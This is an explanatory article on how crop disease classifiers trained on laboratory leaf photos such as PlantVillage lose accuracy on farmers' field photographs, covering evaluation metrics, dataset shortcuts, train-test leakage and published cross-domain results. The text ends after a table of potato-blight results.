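# Crop disease classifiers trained on laboratory images and used on farmers' field photographs

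## How a leaf photograph becomes a diagnosis

A crop disease classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a plant, usually of a single leaf, and returns the name of a disease or the word "healthy". Since about 2015, most have been neural networks. A neural network's output depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using photographs already labelled with a diagnosis. Training takes hours on specialised hardware, but the trained network needs less than a second per photo on an ordinary processor, so it can run on a phone.

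Developers most often have smallholders in mind, farmers with less than about two hectares of land. According to *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), about 85% of the world's roughly 570 million farms are below that size. They hold 9% of agricultural land, but FAO estimates that they produce nearly 60% of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Few of these farmers can show a sick plant to a specialist. Their usual adviser is an extension officer, a government or project employee who visits and trains farmers. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* gives a typical ratio of one officer for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. In Nigeria, there was one officer for more than 6,400 farming households in 2024, against a recommended 800 to 1,000, according to Africa Sustainability Matters in *Nigeria's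 digital agriculture push aims to transform extension services*.

A wrong diagnosis can lead a farmer to waste money on a spray. A fungicide does nothing against a virus, and no pesticide helps a plant that lacks nitrogen. Many farmers could easily make the mistake of spraying a plant that lacks nitrogen. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) studied photos that farmers had sent to FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice service. The service's diagnosis software named nitrogen deficiency more often than any other problem in both India and Nigeria. If an infected plant is wrongly diagnosed as healthy, it stays in the field and infects its neighbours. With a fast-spreading disease such as potato late blight, which caused the Irish famine of the 1840s, this can cost far more than a wasted spray.

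### From pixels to a name

When a farmer photographs a tomato leaf with brown blotches, a classifier typically processes the photo in the same basic steps as the networks in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016). That study first shrank every photo to 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, so the network's whole input is 196,608 numbers. The network receives no information about the location, the date or the field's history.

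The early layers of the network turn these numbers into features. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and, at each position, multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds the results. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the pattern in the grid, for instance an edge between green and brown. Each later convolution layer does the same to the previous layer's output, so its patterns combine simpler ones. After several layers, a feature may respond to something like a dark spot with a pale rim. AlexNet, one of the two networks that Mohanty and colleagues used, has five convolution layers, three further layers that combine their output, and about 60 million weights.

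The network learns the patterns from labelled photos. During training, it classifies a batch of photos, and an algorithm measures how far the answers are from the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Mohanty and colleagues went through their training photos 30 times. They got better results when they started with weights from a network already trained on everyday photographs than with random weights, and most later work also starts with pretrained weights. Training strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the label, even if the pattern is unrelated to the disease.

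The last layer produces one score per class, where a class is one of the possible answers, such as "tomato, late blight". Scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For 38 classes with scores s_1 to s_38 it reads:

```
confidence in class k = exp(s_k) / ( exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_38) )
```

If a classifier has only three classes and gives scores of 5 for early blight, 3 for late blight and 1 for healthy, the exponentials of those scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives confidences of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The classifier returns the top class, early blight, and an app may show the 86.7% beside it.

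That percentage depends only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 would give the same three confidences, so a photo that matches every class badly can look as certain as one that matches a class well. Because the confidences must add up to 1, a plain softmax classifier also has no way to return "none of these". Given a photo of a hand, it will divide its confidence among tomato diseases. It also returns only one answer, even when a plant has two diseases. *The Plant Pathology 2020 challenge dataset to classify foliar disease of apples* (Thapa and colleagues, 2020) describes a cassava disease competition whose organisers deliberately included photos of such plants. Whether predictions made with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time is a separate question, which engineers call calibration.

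Many newer assistants use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Some of these models give a score to each class on a fixed list, much as above. Others answer in words, which must be matched to the class list before they can be scored. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) tested both kinds and counted any written answer that matched no class as wrong. Before training on the task, one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave a usable label for only 21% of photos, even with four candidates to choose from. After training, it did so for 99.9%.

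### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

Developers judge a classifier on photos it did not train on. As Xu, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Plant disease recognition datasets in the age of deep learning*, they usually split one collection of photos into a training set to tune the weights, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. Most researchers split at random, which can inflate the score. If a collection holds several shots of the same leaf, some may land in the training set and others in the test set, and the score then partly reflects the model's memory of that leaf. To prevent this, Mohanty and colleagues kept all shots of one leaf in the same set, but they knew which shots belonged together for only 41,112 of their 54,306 images. It matters more for farmers that, even with a clean split, the test photos come from the same collection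 as the training photos, so the score is a reliable guide to performance on new photos only if those resemble the collection too.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test photos for which the classifier's top class is right. It works badly when some diseases are rare. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) lists the cassava leaves in FieldPlant, a dataset photographed on plantations in Cameroon, by class: 1,898 with mosaic disease, 29 with bacterial blight and the rest in three other classes. A classifier that called all 29 blighted leaves mosaic and got every other leaf right would be more than 98% accurate on these photos but would miss every case of blight.

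| Class | Leaves | Named correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 1,898 | 1,898 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.992 |
| Healthy | 421 | 421 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown leaf spot | 213 | 213 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root rot | 77 | 77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacterial blight | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 2,609 out of 2,638, or 98.9%. A farmer with bacterial blight would get the wrong answer every time.

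Macro-F1 reveals this failure. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, so the class with 29 blighted leaves counts as much as the class with 1,898 mosaic leaves. Here it is 3.992 / 5, or 0.80, which some papers report as 80.

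Macro-F1, though, is noisy when many classes have few test photos. In the test labels that Ganesh and colleagues used, 116 of 250 disease classes had fewer than ten photos. Classifying one more photo correctly or incorrectly changes the recall of such a class by over ten percentage points, and macro-F1 gives that change the same weight as a change in a class with thousands of photos.

### PlantVillage

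Much of the field's reported success rests on one collection of images. Hughes and Salathé (2015), in *An open access repository of images on plant health*, announced the release of more than 50,000 leaf photos through PlantVillage, a crop health website they had founded. The version Mohanty and colleagues used has 54,306 images of 14 crops and 26 diseases, though other counts differ by a few images. Twelve of the crops also have photos of healthy leaves, which makes 38 classes, each a pair of crop and condition.

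Two technicians took most of the photos at research stations of American universities. In field trials where the crop had one known disease, they pulled leaves off the plants and laid them on grey or black paper. They photographed each leaf outdoors, in sun or under cloud, usually four to seven times with the same model of camera, turning it between shots. Afterwards the team cropped away most of the background and rotated the pictures so every leaf tip pointed up. Plant pathologists made the diagnoses, and had often infected the plants themselves.

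The collection's images are unevenly spread across crops and classes. Tomato accounts for 18,162 images, a third of the total. The largest class, oranges with citrus greening, has 5,507 images, and the smallest, healthy potato, has 152. Five crops have only one class. All 5,090 soybean leaves are healthy, for example, so a classifier trained on PlantVillage can at best label a diseased soybean leaf "healthy soybean". The collection has no wheat, rice, cassava or banana. Of the ten crops that FarmerChat's software identified most often in farmers' photos, PlantVillage covers four: maize, potato, tomato and pepper.

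PlantVillage still became the standard dataset. Convolutional networks had just transformed image recognition and needed thousands of labelled examples, and nobody had published a verified plant disease collection close to this size. Hughes and Salathé put the photos under an open licence and invited outside programmers to compete on them, and a public contest on AIcrowd, the *PlantVillage disease classification challenge*, used the same 38 classes. The fixed set of classes made results easy to compare, and the scores were high. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, counted 516 citations by June 2022, four times as many as any other public plant disease dataset on the same list, and found that most papers reported accuracies above 98%. Mohanty and colleagues had reached 99.35%, but their accuracy fell to 31.4% on photos from the internet.

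### Four kinds of photograph

Authors use "real-world" and "in the field" loosely, and much confusion about how well these tools work comes from mixing up four kinds of picture.

A laboratory image shows a single detached leaf against a plain background, as in PlantVillage. The term describes how the picture looks, so it includes pictures taken outdoors, as PlantVillage's were. Photographs of leaves from real farms can look much the same. For *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of radish, potato and pointed gourd, the team harvested diseased specimens from farm plots and photographed them with ordinary phones under controlled lighting, from five set angles.

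Web images come from internet searches, and their labels come from captions or from someone's judgement by eye. Mohanty and colleagues found their 121 external test photos through Bing, and a team member checked them visually. PlantDoc, a popular collection of about 2,600 images, also came from internet searches. Hilal and colleagues note that many of its pictures carry watermarks and that some were taken in laboratories. People often post such pictures to illustrate a disease, so the pictures probably lean towards clear, typical symptoms.

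Field images show plants growing in a field, and researchers or trained collectors usually take them. FieldPlant's 5,170 photos are field images. The background is real, but the photographer knows what a symptom looks like and frames the shot around it.

A farmer photo is a field image that a farmer takes with their own phone to get a diagnosis. Ganesh and colleagues had about 1.16 million of them from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most without any text. They describe poor light, camera shake and subjects ranging from one leaf to a whole field, a hand or a farm animal. The service's automatic quality check rejected 46.8% of the photos it checked. The check used another AI model, which sometimes gave different answers for the same image, so the true share of unusable photos may well be lower.

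The labels in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Mooraj and colleagues call the 121 web images used by Mohanty's team "field images" and describe PlantDoc as field-based. Hilal and colleagues list a Ugandan bean dataset as laboratory data in one place but write elsewhere that its photos come from fields. To interpret a claim that a model "works on field images", readers therefore need to know who took the pictures and why.

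### How the data can shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the photos a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. The source is the setting that supplied the training images, and the target is the setting where people will use the model. The shift can take several forms, and all of them can occur on one farm at once.

- The appearance of the images changes while the diseases stay the same. Soil and weeds replace grey paper, the camera is cheaper, the leaf is older or half in shadow.
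- The mix of diseases changes, which is label shift. Healthy leaves make up 7% of PlantVillage's potato images. Among FarmerChat photos with an identified crop, the software labelled 68.7% healthy in Ethiopia and 32.7% in India.
- The meaning of a label changes. FieldPlant has one large tomato class, "brown spots", with 1,978 leaves. PlantVillage has separate classes for early blight, Septoria leaf spot, target spot and bacterial spot, any of which can leave brown spots on a tomato leaf.
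- Crops or diseases turn up that the model has never seen. More than half of the Ethiopian photos with an identified crop showed wheat, and a classifier trained on PlantVillage would have to give each of them the name of some other plant.

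## What a classifier learns from laboratory images besides the disease

Each field trial that PlantVillage's technicians visited had one known disease, so all the photos from a visit had the same label. Hughes and Salathé describe outdoor photography with the camera in automatic mode, so the brightness and colour of a picture also depended partly on that day's weather. They wanted varied light because farmers would photograph in all conditions, but they describe no attempt to balance it across the classes. If the technicians visited the late blight trial on a bright morning and the early blight trial under cloud, a classifier could separate the two diseases by brightness alone.

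Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. Ordinary training favours shortcuts because it changes the network very little once the network is confident in the correct class. The usual error for one photo is −log(c), where c is that confidence, and the gradient that raises the class's score has size 1 − c. At the start, c is about 1/38, or 0.026, so the gradient is 0.97. If the shade of the paper is enough to raise c to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01, and training does very little more to teach the network what the lesions look like. Lesions vary from leaf to leaf, while the paper looks much the same throughout a session, so the shade will often be the easier pattern to learn.

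If a dataset records dates, researchers can measure how closely the photo session is associated with the disease. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined 5,767 photos of six greenhouse crops, each stored with a series of sensor readings from the greenhouse. Photos from the same visit often shared a series, and 98.4% of the shared series appeared with only one disease. Kang then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on only the date and time of each photo. With a random split, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.899 over 25 classes. When Kang kept all photos with the same sensor series on one side of the split, the score fell to 0.595. On an earlier study's split, the random forest scored 0.9095, compared with 0.8779 for that study's image classifier. That split was also flawed because 31.5%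 of its test images were in the training set.

### Eight pixels of background

Noyan looked for shortcuts in PlantVillage by keeping only eight pixels from each photo, the four corners and the middle of each side, which make up less than 0.1% of the background. A random forest with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library trained on 80% of these eight-pixel samples and classified the other 20%. As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on uniform backgrounds, where the edge pixels should not help identify the digit. Another test used only a single measure of each PlantVillage photo's blur, which should be similar across diseases.

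| Input to the random forest | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Eight edge pixels, PlantVillage | 49.0% | 2.6% |
| Eight edge pixels, handwritten digits | 11.7% | 10% |
| Blur of the whole photo, PlantVillage | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Blur of the leaf alone | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Blur of the background alone | 10.8% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% baseline is too low because it assumes that all 38 classes are the same size. Oranges with citrus greening make up 10.1% of PlantVillage, so a program that always gave that answer would be right that often. Guessing each class as often as it occurs would be right about 4.7% of the time. Accuracy from the eight pixels is well above both figures. The blur scores are close to 10.1%, so they are much weaker evidence than the comparison with 2.6% suggests.

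Noyan's claim that the eight pixels contain no information about disease is nearly true. Maize and squash leaves were too large for one frame, so the technicians photographed them in sections, and some edge pixels in those photos may show leaf. But the two crops make up only about a tenth of the collection, too little to explain a score of 49.0%. The random split is a bigger problem, because it can put photos of one leaf in both the training and test sets, and those photos share the same light and presumably the same sheet of paper. Part of the score may therefore come from matching individual sheets, not from differences between classes. Noyan did not repeat the test with each leaf's photos kept together.

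### Why cutting out the background is not a cure

If the background paper gives the classifier a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to cut the leaf out of the photo. Mohanty and colleagues tried this in 2016, as part of a comparison designed to find out whether the network was learning about plant diseases or only the quirks of the collection. Their script cut out each leaf and also corrected colour casts, which they found "very strong" in some parts of the collection. Their best network reached a mean F1 of 0.9925 on the cut-out leaves, 0.9934 on the original colour photos and 0.9800 on greyscale versions.

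The high score on cut-out leaves does not show that the network relies only on signs of disease. Noyan explains why by distinguishing background bias from capture bias. Background bias comes from the setting, as when photos of fish nearly always show water. PlantVillage should have little of it, since grey paper has no natural link to any disease. Capture bias comes from the camera, the light and the photographer's habits, and it affects the whole picture. Low sun tints the leaf as well as the paper, and a shaky hand blurs both. After the paper is removed from the image, a network can still use the tint, sharpness and shadows on the leaf.

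Noyan's measurement supports this less well than the reasoning does. Noyan counts the 10.0% accuracy from the leaf's blur alone as bias that survived the background's removal, but always answering "citrus greening" would have scored as much. Some of that score could even come from the disease, because many measures of blur also respond to fine texture, and a spotted leaf has more of that than a smooth one. Stronger evidence is that the network whose accuracy fell to 31.4% on web images had trained on cut-out leaves. Removing the background can even reduce accuracy on field images. In *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification*, Fenu and Malloci (2022) found that it lowered the accuracy of three networks on field images of coffee leaves by 12 to 14 points.

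### Several photographs of one leaf

PlantVillage has four to seven photos of most leaves, so a random split leaks information about the test photos into training by putting photos of the same leaf in both sets. At four to seven photos per leaf, its 54,306 images would show only about 7,800 to 13,600 different leaves.

A random split leaves almost none of the test photos independent of the training set. If a leaf has n photos and 20% of all photos go into the test set, the chance that a given test photo has no companion in training is:

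```
0.2^(n − 1)
```

With four photos of each leaf, 99.2% of the test photos would have another picture of the same leaf in the training set. With seven, more than 99.99% would.

Leakage between training and test photos does not explain the 99% accuracy on PlantVillage. Mohanty and colleagues reached 99.35% while keeping all photos of the same leaf on one side of the split for most of the collection. With the same precaution and only a fifth of the collection used for training, accuracy was 98.21%. They did not test a purely random split, so their results do not show how much it would have raised accuracy. They do show that a network can score about 99% on leaves mostly absent from its training data when the test photos come from the same collection and share the same cues unrelated to disease.

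Leakage between training and test sets can also raise scores on photos taken outside the laboratory. Wang and Choi (2026), in *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, found plant and greenhouse numbers in the file names of 6,000 strawberry images from Korean greenhouses. For each of three disorders, the 1,000 diseased images came from only 33 to 73 plants, many of which a fixed camera had photographed every hour. Under a random split, 91.9% to 99.8% of the diseased plants appeared in both training and test sets. Keeping all images of a plant in the same set lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on each class, by up to 0.082, and doing the same for each greenhouse lowered it by up to 0.173. The greenhouse has such a large effect because no greenhouse supplied both healthy and diseased images, so any trace of the site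 predicts the label.

Researchers can easily avoid putting photos of the same PlantVillage leaf in both the training and test sets. The dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face provides a leaf number for each image, a ready-made split that keeps photos of each leaf together, and a warning that other splits will bias the result. Many researchers still split by image. *GreenAid*, a study of a diagnosis system, used an 87,000-image version of PlantVillage that includes altered copies of the photos. It split the dataset by image on the grounds that there were no plant identifiers, and acknowledges that its scores may be an upper bound.

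Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding flipped, rotated or brightened copies of its photos, a step called augmentation. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the test set can contain a mirror image of a training photo. Gerz (2025), in *Towards Reliable Data Augmentation in Machine Learning*, found that augmenting before splitting inflated a standard detection score by up to 66 percentage points in tests on tomato disease and rice pest detection.

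### What pixel maps can show

The eight-pixel test shows that PlantVillage contains a shortcut, but not that a deep network trained on whole photos uses it. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, makes the same distinction between a cue that is available and one that the model uses. To check whether a model uses a cue, researchers often map the pixels that influenced its prediction.

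Mohanty and colleagues published an early picture of a network's first-layer responses to an apple leaf with cedar apple rust. The responses were strong at the diseased spots. But the first layer of almost any image network responds to edges and patches of contrasting colour, and rust spots have both, so the picture is weak evidence of how the network reached its diagnosis.

Grad-CAM, now the most common method, uses one of the last convolution layers. It calculates how much each feature in that layer raises the score of the chosen class, then uses these amounts as weights to combine the features into a heat map over the photo. The map is coarse. For a photo 224 pixels wide, it is often a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, an area larger than many lesions.

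A heat map that highlights the paper behind the leaf is good evidence of a shortcut. A map that highlights the leaf is much harder to interpret, because it shows which area mattered but not which property of that area. A network that relies on a lesion's texture and one that relies on the leaf's tint could produce the same map. Capture bias affects the leaf as well as its surroundings, so a map that highlights the leaf cannot rule it out. Authors also tend to print a handful of examples and judge them by eye. The cervical cell study also measured how much of the heat fell outside the cell, comparing leaky splits with clean ones.

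Measuring accuracy with part of the photo hidden shows more reliably than a saliency map whether a classifier uses the background. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) reports this test on 15 PlantVillage classes of tomato, potato and pepper. The network scored 98.97% on the original photos, 96.62% on leaves cut out and placed on black, and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf blacked out. Always naming the largest class would score about 15.5%, so the backgrounds helped only a little.

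That result makes ordinary classifiers look less reliant on the background than they are, however, because Molhi and colleagues had already trained this network on photos with the background removed or replaced by noise. They did not report the same test on the network before that training. Their background pictures also still show the leaf's outline, and may include badly discoloured tissue because they identified the leaf by colour. They conclude that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf, a figure they get by dividing the drop from 98.97 to 23.58 by 98.97. That conclusion does not follow, since a network may be able to classify many photos correctly from either the leaf or the background alone. Tests of this kind also cannot separate the effect of the lesion from that of the light that fell on it.

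### Would more photographs have been enough?

Mohanty and colleagues attributed the failure on web images to a shortage of data. They wrote that "more (and more variable) data alone will be sufficient" to raise accuracy substantially, and that collection was under way. Noyan replies that if the cause is bias in the dataset, adding photos will not fix it and may introduce new shortcuts. Noyan's example is Ferentinos's 58-class extension of PlantVillage, in which 18 classes had only field images and 28 had only laboratory images, so a classifier can rule out some classes from the style of a photo.

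The two positions are closer than they sound, because Noyan accepts that carefully chosen additions can help. The effect of added photos depends on whether they add variety within each class or between classes. If late blight and early blight both appear in sun and in cloud, the light does not help the classifier tell them apart. If the added sunny photos are all of late blight, they strengthen the link between sunlight and that disease, which the classifier can use as a shortcut.

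A large modern collection gives Noyan's warning some support. For *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) started with 117,546 images of single leaves, fruits, whole plants and field scenes. They removed duplicates, including 3,233 pairs split between the old training and test sets, and then tried to predict the 120 classes from inputs that should carry little or no information about disease. The image files' technical metadata gave 20.62% accuracy, and the borders of the pictures gave 23.74%. Thumbnails of 16 by 16 pixels gave 30.59%, though a thumbnail can legitimately show whether the subject is a fruit or a leaf. Always naming the largest class would score about 4%. A full network reached 98.51% on the cleaned collection, but Ahmed and Abbas note that this does not establish how it would do on unseen farms. The collection was large and varied, but its variety was not planned for each class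 and did not remove the cues unrelated to disease.

These tests do not refute Mohanty and colleagues' prediction about accuracy on new photos, because they do not measure that accuracy. A direct trial would train two networks on PlantVillage plus the same number of field images. One network would get field images of every class, taken on farms where each photographer covered several diseases and healthy plants in the same visit. The other would get field images of only half the classes. Both would then classify photos of all the classes from farms that had supplied no training data. If volume and variety are enough, the two networks should improve by similar amounts. If Noyan is right, the second should lag well behind, even if it scores near 99% on held-out photos from its own collection. Repeating the eight-pixel test on each training set, with all photos of each leaf kept together, would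 show whether the added images had weakened or strengthened the shortcut.

Neither Noyan nor Mohanty and colleagues ran such a trial. Noyan advises preventing the problem when collecting the photos, by listing beforehand the conditions that could affect a picture and then holding them constant or randomising them. For leaf photos, that could mean alternating healthy and diseased leaves on the same sheet within the same hour. It may be too late to fix the problem once the photos are taken. Testing a model on strawberry images from an unseen greenhouse can expose the shortcut, but no greenhouse supplied both the healthy and diseased plants that could be used to train it away.

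## How much accuracy is lost between laboratory and field images

The best-known measure of the loss is the fall from 99.35% to 31.4% that Mohanty and colleagues found on web images. The lower figure rests on only 121 photos, which came from sources the team trusted, such as the websites of university extension services. The network named 38 of them correctly. With so few photos, the luck of the draw matters, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

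```
0.314 ± 1.96 × √(0.314 × 0.686 / 121) = 0.314 ± 0.083
```

The network's accuracy on photos of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 40%.

The team also tested its networks on a second set of 119 web images, where accuracy was 31.69%. This is close to the result for the first set, but the match is only limited reassurance. The team had trained networks in 60 configurations, and the "best model" it reported was trained on cut-out leaves for the first set and on the original colour photos for the second. If the team chose each best model by its score on the web images, as the wording suggests, a network chosen before testing on those images would probably have done worse.

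Some errors came from misidentifying the crop, which a farmer normally knows. When Mohanty and colleagues told the network which crop each of the 121 photos showed, 20 of the 83 errors disappeared and accuracy rose to 47.9%. Guessing among the diseases of the right crop would have scored about 22%, excluding crops with only one class. An app that listed the network's top five classes would have included the correct one for only 52.9% of the photos.

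The 2016 study did not test any field images, although some later papers cite it as if it had. Few researchers tested their networks on outside photos. Of the 19 studies examined in the 2019 review *Convolutional Neural Networks for the Automatic Identification of Plant Diseases*, 11 had no test set separate from the photos used to tune the network, and six used part of a single collection as their test set. Only two, including the one by Mohanty and colleagues, used an explicitly independent test set.

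### Training on one kind of image and testing on the other

In 2018, Ferentinos compared laboratory images with actual field images, using an enlarged PlantVillage collection of 87,848 images in 58 classes. The best network reached 99.5% accuracy on held-out photos from the same mix of laboratory and field images. A network trained only on laboratory images correctly identified about 33% of field images, while one trained only on field images correctly identified about 66% of laboratory images. The difference is probably because field images vary more, so a network trained on them has to learn features that remain useful when light and background change.

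The collection was poorly suited to this experiment because, by Noyan's count, 46 of its 58 classes had only laboratory images or only field images. A network cannot identify a disease that was missing from its training, so only the other 12 classes can fairly be used to train a network in one setting and test it in the other. The same imbalance may have inflated the 99.5% figure, through the shortcut that Noyan described.

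PlantDoc, released in 2020, gave researchers a test set outside PlantVillage. Its images come from the web, so it does not measure accuracy on field images either. Some of its labels are also unreliable, which can lower even a good classifier's score. *GreenAid* cites earlier work in which a vision transformer, a type of network described below, was trained on PlantVillage and scored 48% on 27 PlantDoc classes. A more elaborate version scored 68%. Both scores are well above 31.4%, but the photos and classes were different.

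In the same survey, an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions, scored 99.69% on PlantVillage, 83% on FieldPlant and 60% on PlantDoc, which *GreenAid* presents as a steady decline from laboratory to field. This comparison may be misleading because FieldPlant contains thousands of cassava leaves and PlantVillage has none, so an ensemble trained only on PlantVillage would have misclassified all of them. Its developers probably retrained it on each dataset or left out the unfamiliar classes. If they retrained it, the three scores show how hard each dataset is and don't measure how much accuracy a PlantVillage classifier loses in the field.

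### A larger comparison, and what its lowest score means

Mooraj and colleagues compared seven models on AgriPath-LF16, a collection of 111,307 images in 65 classes that they built by merging twelve public datasets. They marked each image as laboratory or field according to its source, so PlantDoc's web images count as field images. To even out the classes, they drew a subset of 28,482 images and kept a tenth of it for testing. They trained every model three times, once on both kinds of image, once on laboratory images only and once on field images only.

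The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for four of the models. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is several years newer. CLIP was trained to match web images with their captions, and for this test the team trained only one new layer on top of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model that gives its diagnosis as text.

| Model | Trained on both: laboratory / field score | Trained on laboratory only: laboratory / field score | Trained on field only: laboratory / field score |
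|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 4.3 | 13.4 / 73.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1 / 74.6 | 97.5 / 6.3 | 12.8 / 78.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95.6 / 74.5 | 95.8 / 11.0 | 17.4 / 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.8 / 78.4 | 94.1 / 24.6 | 20.7 / 73.8 |

ResNet-50's fall from 96.7 on laboratory images to 4.3 on field images is the most dramatic in this literature. The field score stayed between 3.5 and 4.8 across nine combinations of batch size and learning rate, so the fall was not a fluke of one training run. But it reflects both a change in how the photos look and a change in which diseases are included.

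Laboratory images cover only 45 of the 65 classes. They come from three source datasets with no crops in common: PlantVillage, with 38 classes, a Bangladeshi rice collection with four and an olive collection with three. The other 20 classes occur only in field images, so a network trained only on laboratory images scores zero on each of them. Most or all of these 20 must be diseases of rice, apple, maize and strawberry, the crops for which Mooraj and colleagues added separate field collections. One rice collection, for example, has ten classes, while the laboratory images of rice have four.

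Olives and oranges appear only in laboratory images, so at most 61 classes have any field images. A network that could not recognize 20 of these classes but classified the rest perfectly would score at most 41/61, or 67%, on field images.

Photos of unknown diseases also lower the scores of the known classes, because the network has to give each of those photos a label. If a known class has 20 field photos and the network finds 15 of them without any false alarms, its F1 is 0.86. If the network also gives that label to 30 photos of diseases it has never seen, precision drops to 15 / 45 and F1 to 0.46. This probably happens often in AgriPath's field test. Classes with a balanced mix of images have at most 23 field photos in the test set, while a class with only field images can fill its whole quota with them, about 44 on average. The 20 unknown classes therefore probably supply more than half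 of the field test photos.

These effects make 4.3 a poor measure of how much appearance matters, but they do not fully explain the collapse. Leaving out the zeros for unknown classes raises the average only to between 6 and 8. The false alarms must hide some further ability, but how much cannot be determined from the published scores.

The score of 69.9 after training on both kinds of image needs a similar correction, because the laboratory and field averages cover different diseases. The laboratory average must leave out the 20 classes without laboratory images, since it could not otherwise exceed 69. Mooraj and colleagues therefore looked separately at 12 classes that had a balanced mix of laboratory and field images in training and at least 11 field photos in the test set. On laboratory images of these classes, all three model families had an F1 of 0.93 to 0.94. On field images, F1 fell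 by 0.118 for the convolutional network, 0.147 for the model that matches images with captions, and 0.106 for the one that writes its answers.

When the diseases are the same and the network was trained on many laboratory and field photos, the loss is 0.11 to 0.15, about half the ResNet-50 loss in the full table. For eight classes with mostly laboratory images in training, the losses were larger: 0.264, 0.232 and 0.182 in the same order. Differences of a few hundredths between families mean little, since a single photo changes the recall of a class by 4 to 9 percentage points.

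### Field images are harder even after field training

Part of the loss occurs because field images are harder to classify, even for models trained on them. In AgriPath, models trained only on field images scored between 67 and 79 on field images, about 20 points below the scores of laboratory-trained models on laboratory images. Symptoms in a field photo may be small, shaded or half hidden, and changing the training data does not make them clearer.

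In *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification*, Fenu and Malloci tested five convolutional networks on laboratory and field datasets of the same crop, with equal numbers of photos in every class. For coffee, where the networks only had to tell rust from healthy leaves, accuracy was 12 to 17 percentage points lower on field photos than on laboratory ones. For apples, where they had to distinguish scab, cedar rust and healthy leaves, it was 12 to 38 points lower. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, lost the least accuracy on apples, falling from 99.35% to 87.31%. ResNet-50 lost the most, falling from 92.67% to 54.41%.

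The coffee laboratory images show the undersides of arabica leaves, while the field images show both sides of robusta leaves, so differences in species and leaf side may explain some of the accuracy gap. All five networks used the same learning rate, which may not have suited ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was the weakest of the five on laboratory images as well.

Classifiers do not always lose this much accuracy. The 2019 review describes a wheat classifier by Picon and colleagues that technicians tested through a phone app on 158 photos. Its balanced accuracy was 98% for Septoria and 96% for rust, no lower than its earlier scores. The team had trained it on more than 1,000 photos per class, taken on several plots in Spain and Germany over three seasons. However, the task was easier than most because there were few diseases to choose from and the test photos were taken late in the season, when symptoms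 are clearest.

### Three potato classes in both settings

A test that isolates the effect of appearance needs the same classes in both settings. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) trained seven networks on 2,152 PlantVillage images of potato leaves that were healthy or had early or late blight. They tested the networks on 945 photos of the same classes from other sources: 346 from Peru, 94 from Africa, 224 from a diagnosis app called Farmy and 281 from the internet. The test set therefore mixes web images with photos of plants on farms.

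Three of the networks were convolutional and four were vision transformers. A convolution layer combines only neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the photo into square patches, typically 16 or 32 pixels wide, and uses a calculation called attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the photo. The team also tested two versions of CLIP without training them on plant photos, which is known as zero-shot classification. They wrote six descriptions of each class, with details such as the ringed brown spots of early blight or the large dark patches of late blight. CLIP assigned each photo to the class whose descriptions matched it best.

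| Model | Type | Macro-F1 on the 945 photos |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 30.2 |
| InceptionV3 | Convolutional | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 33.7 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 47.1 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 61.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | 56.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | 66.3 |

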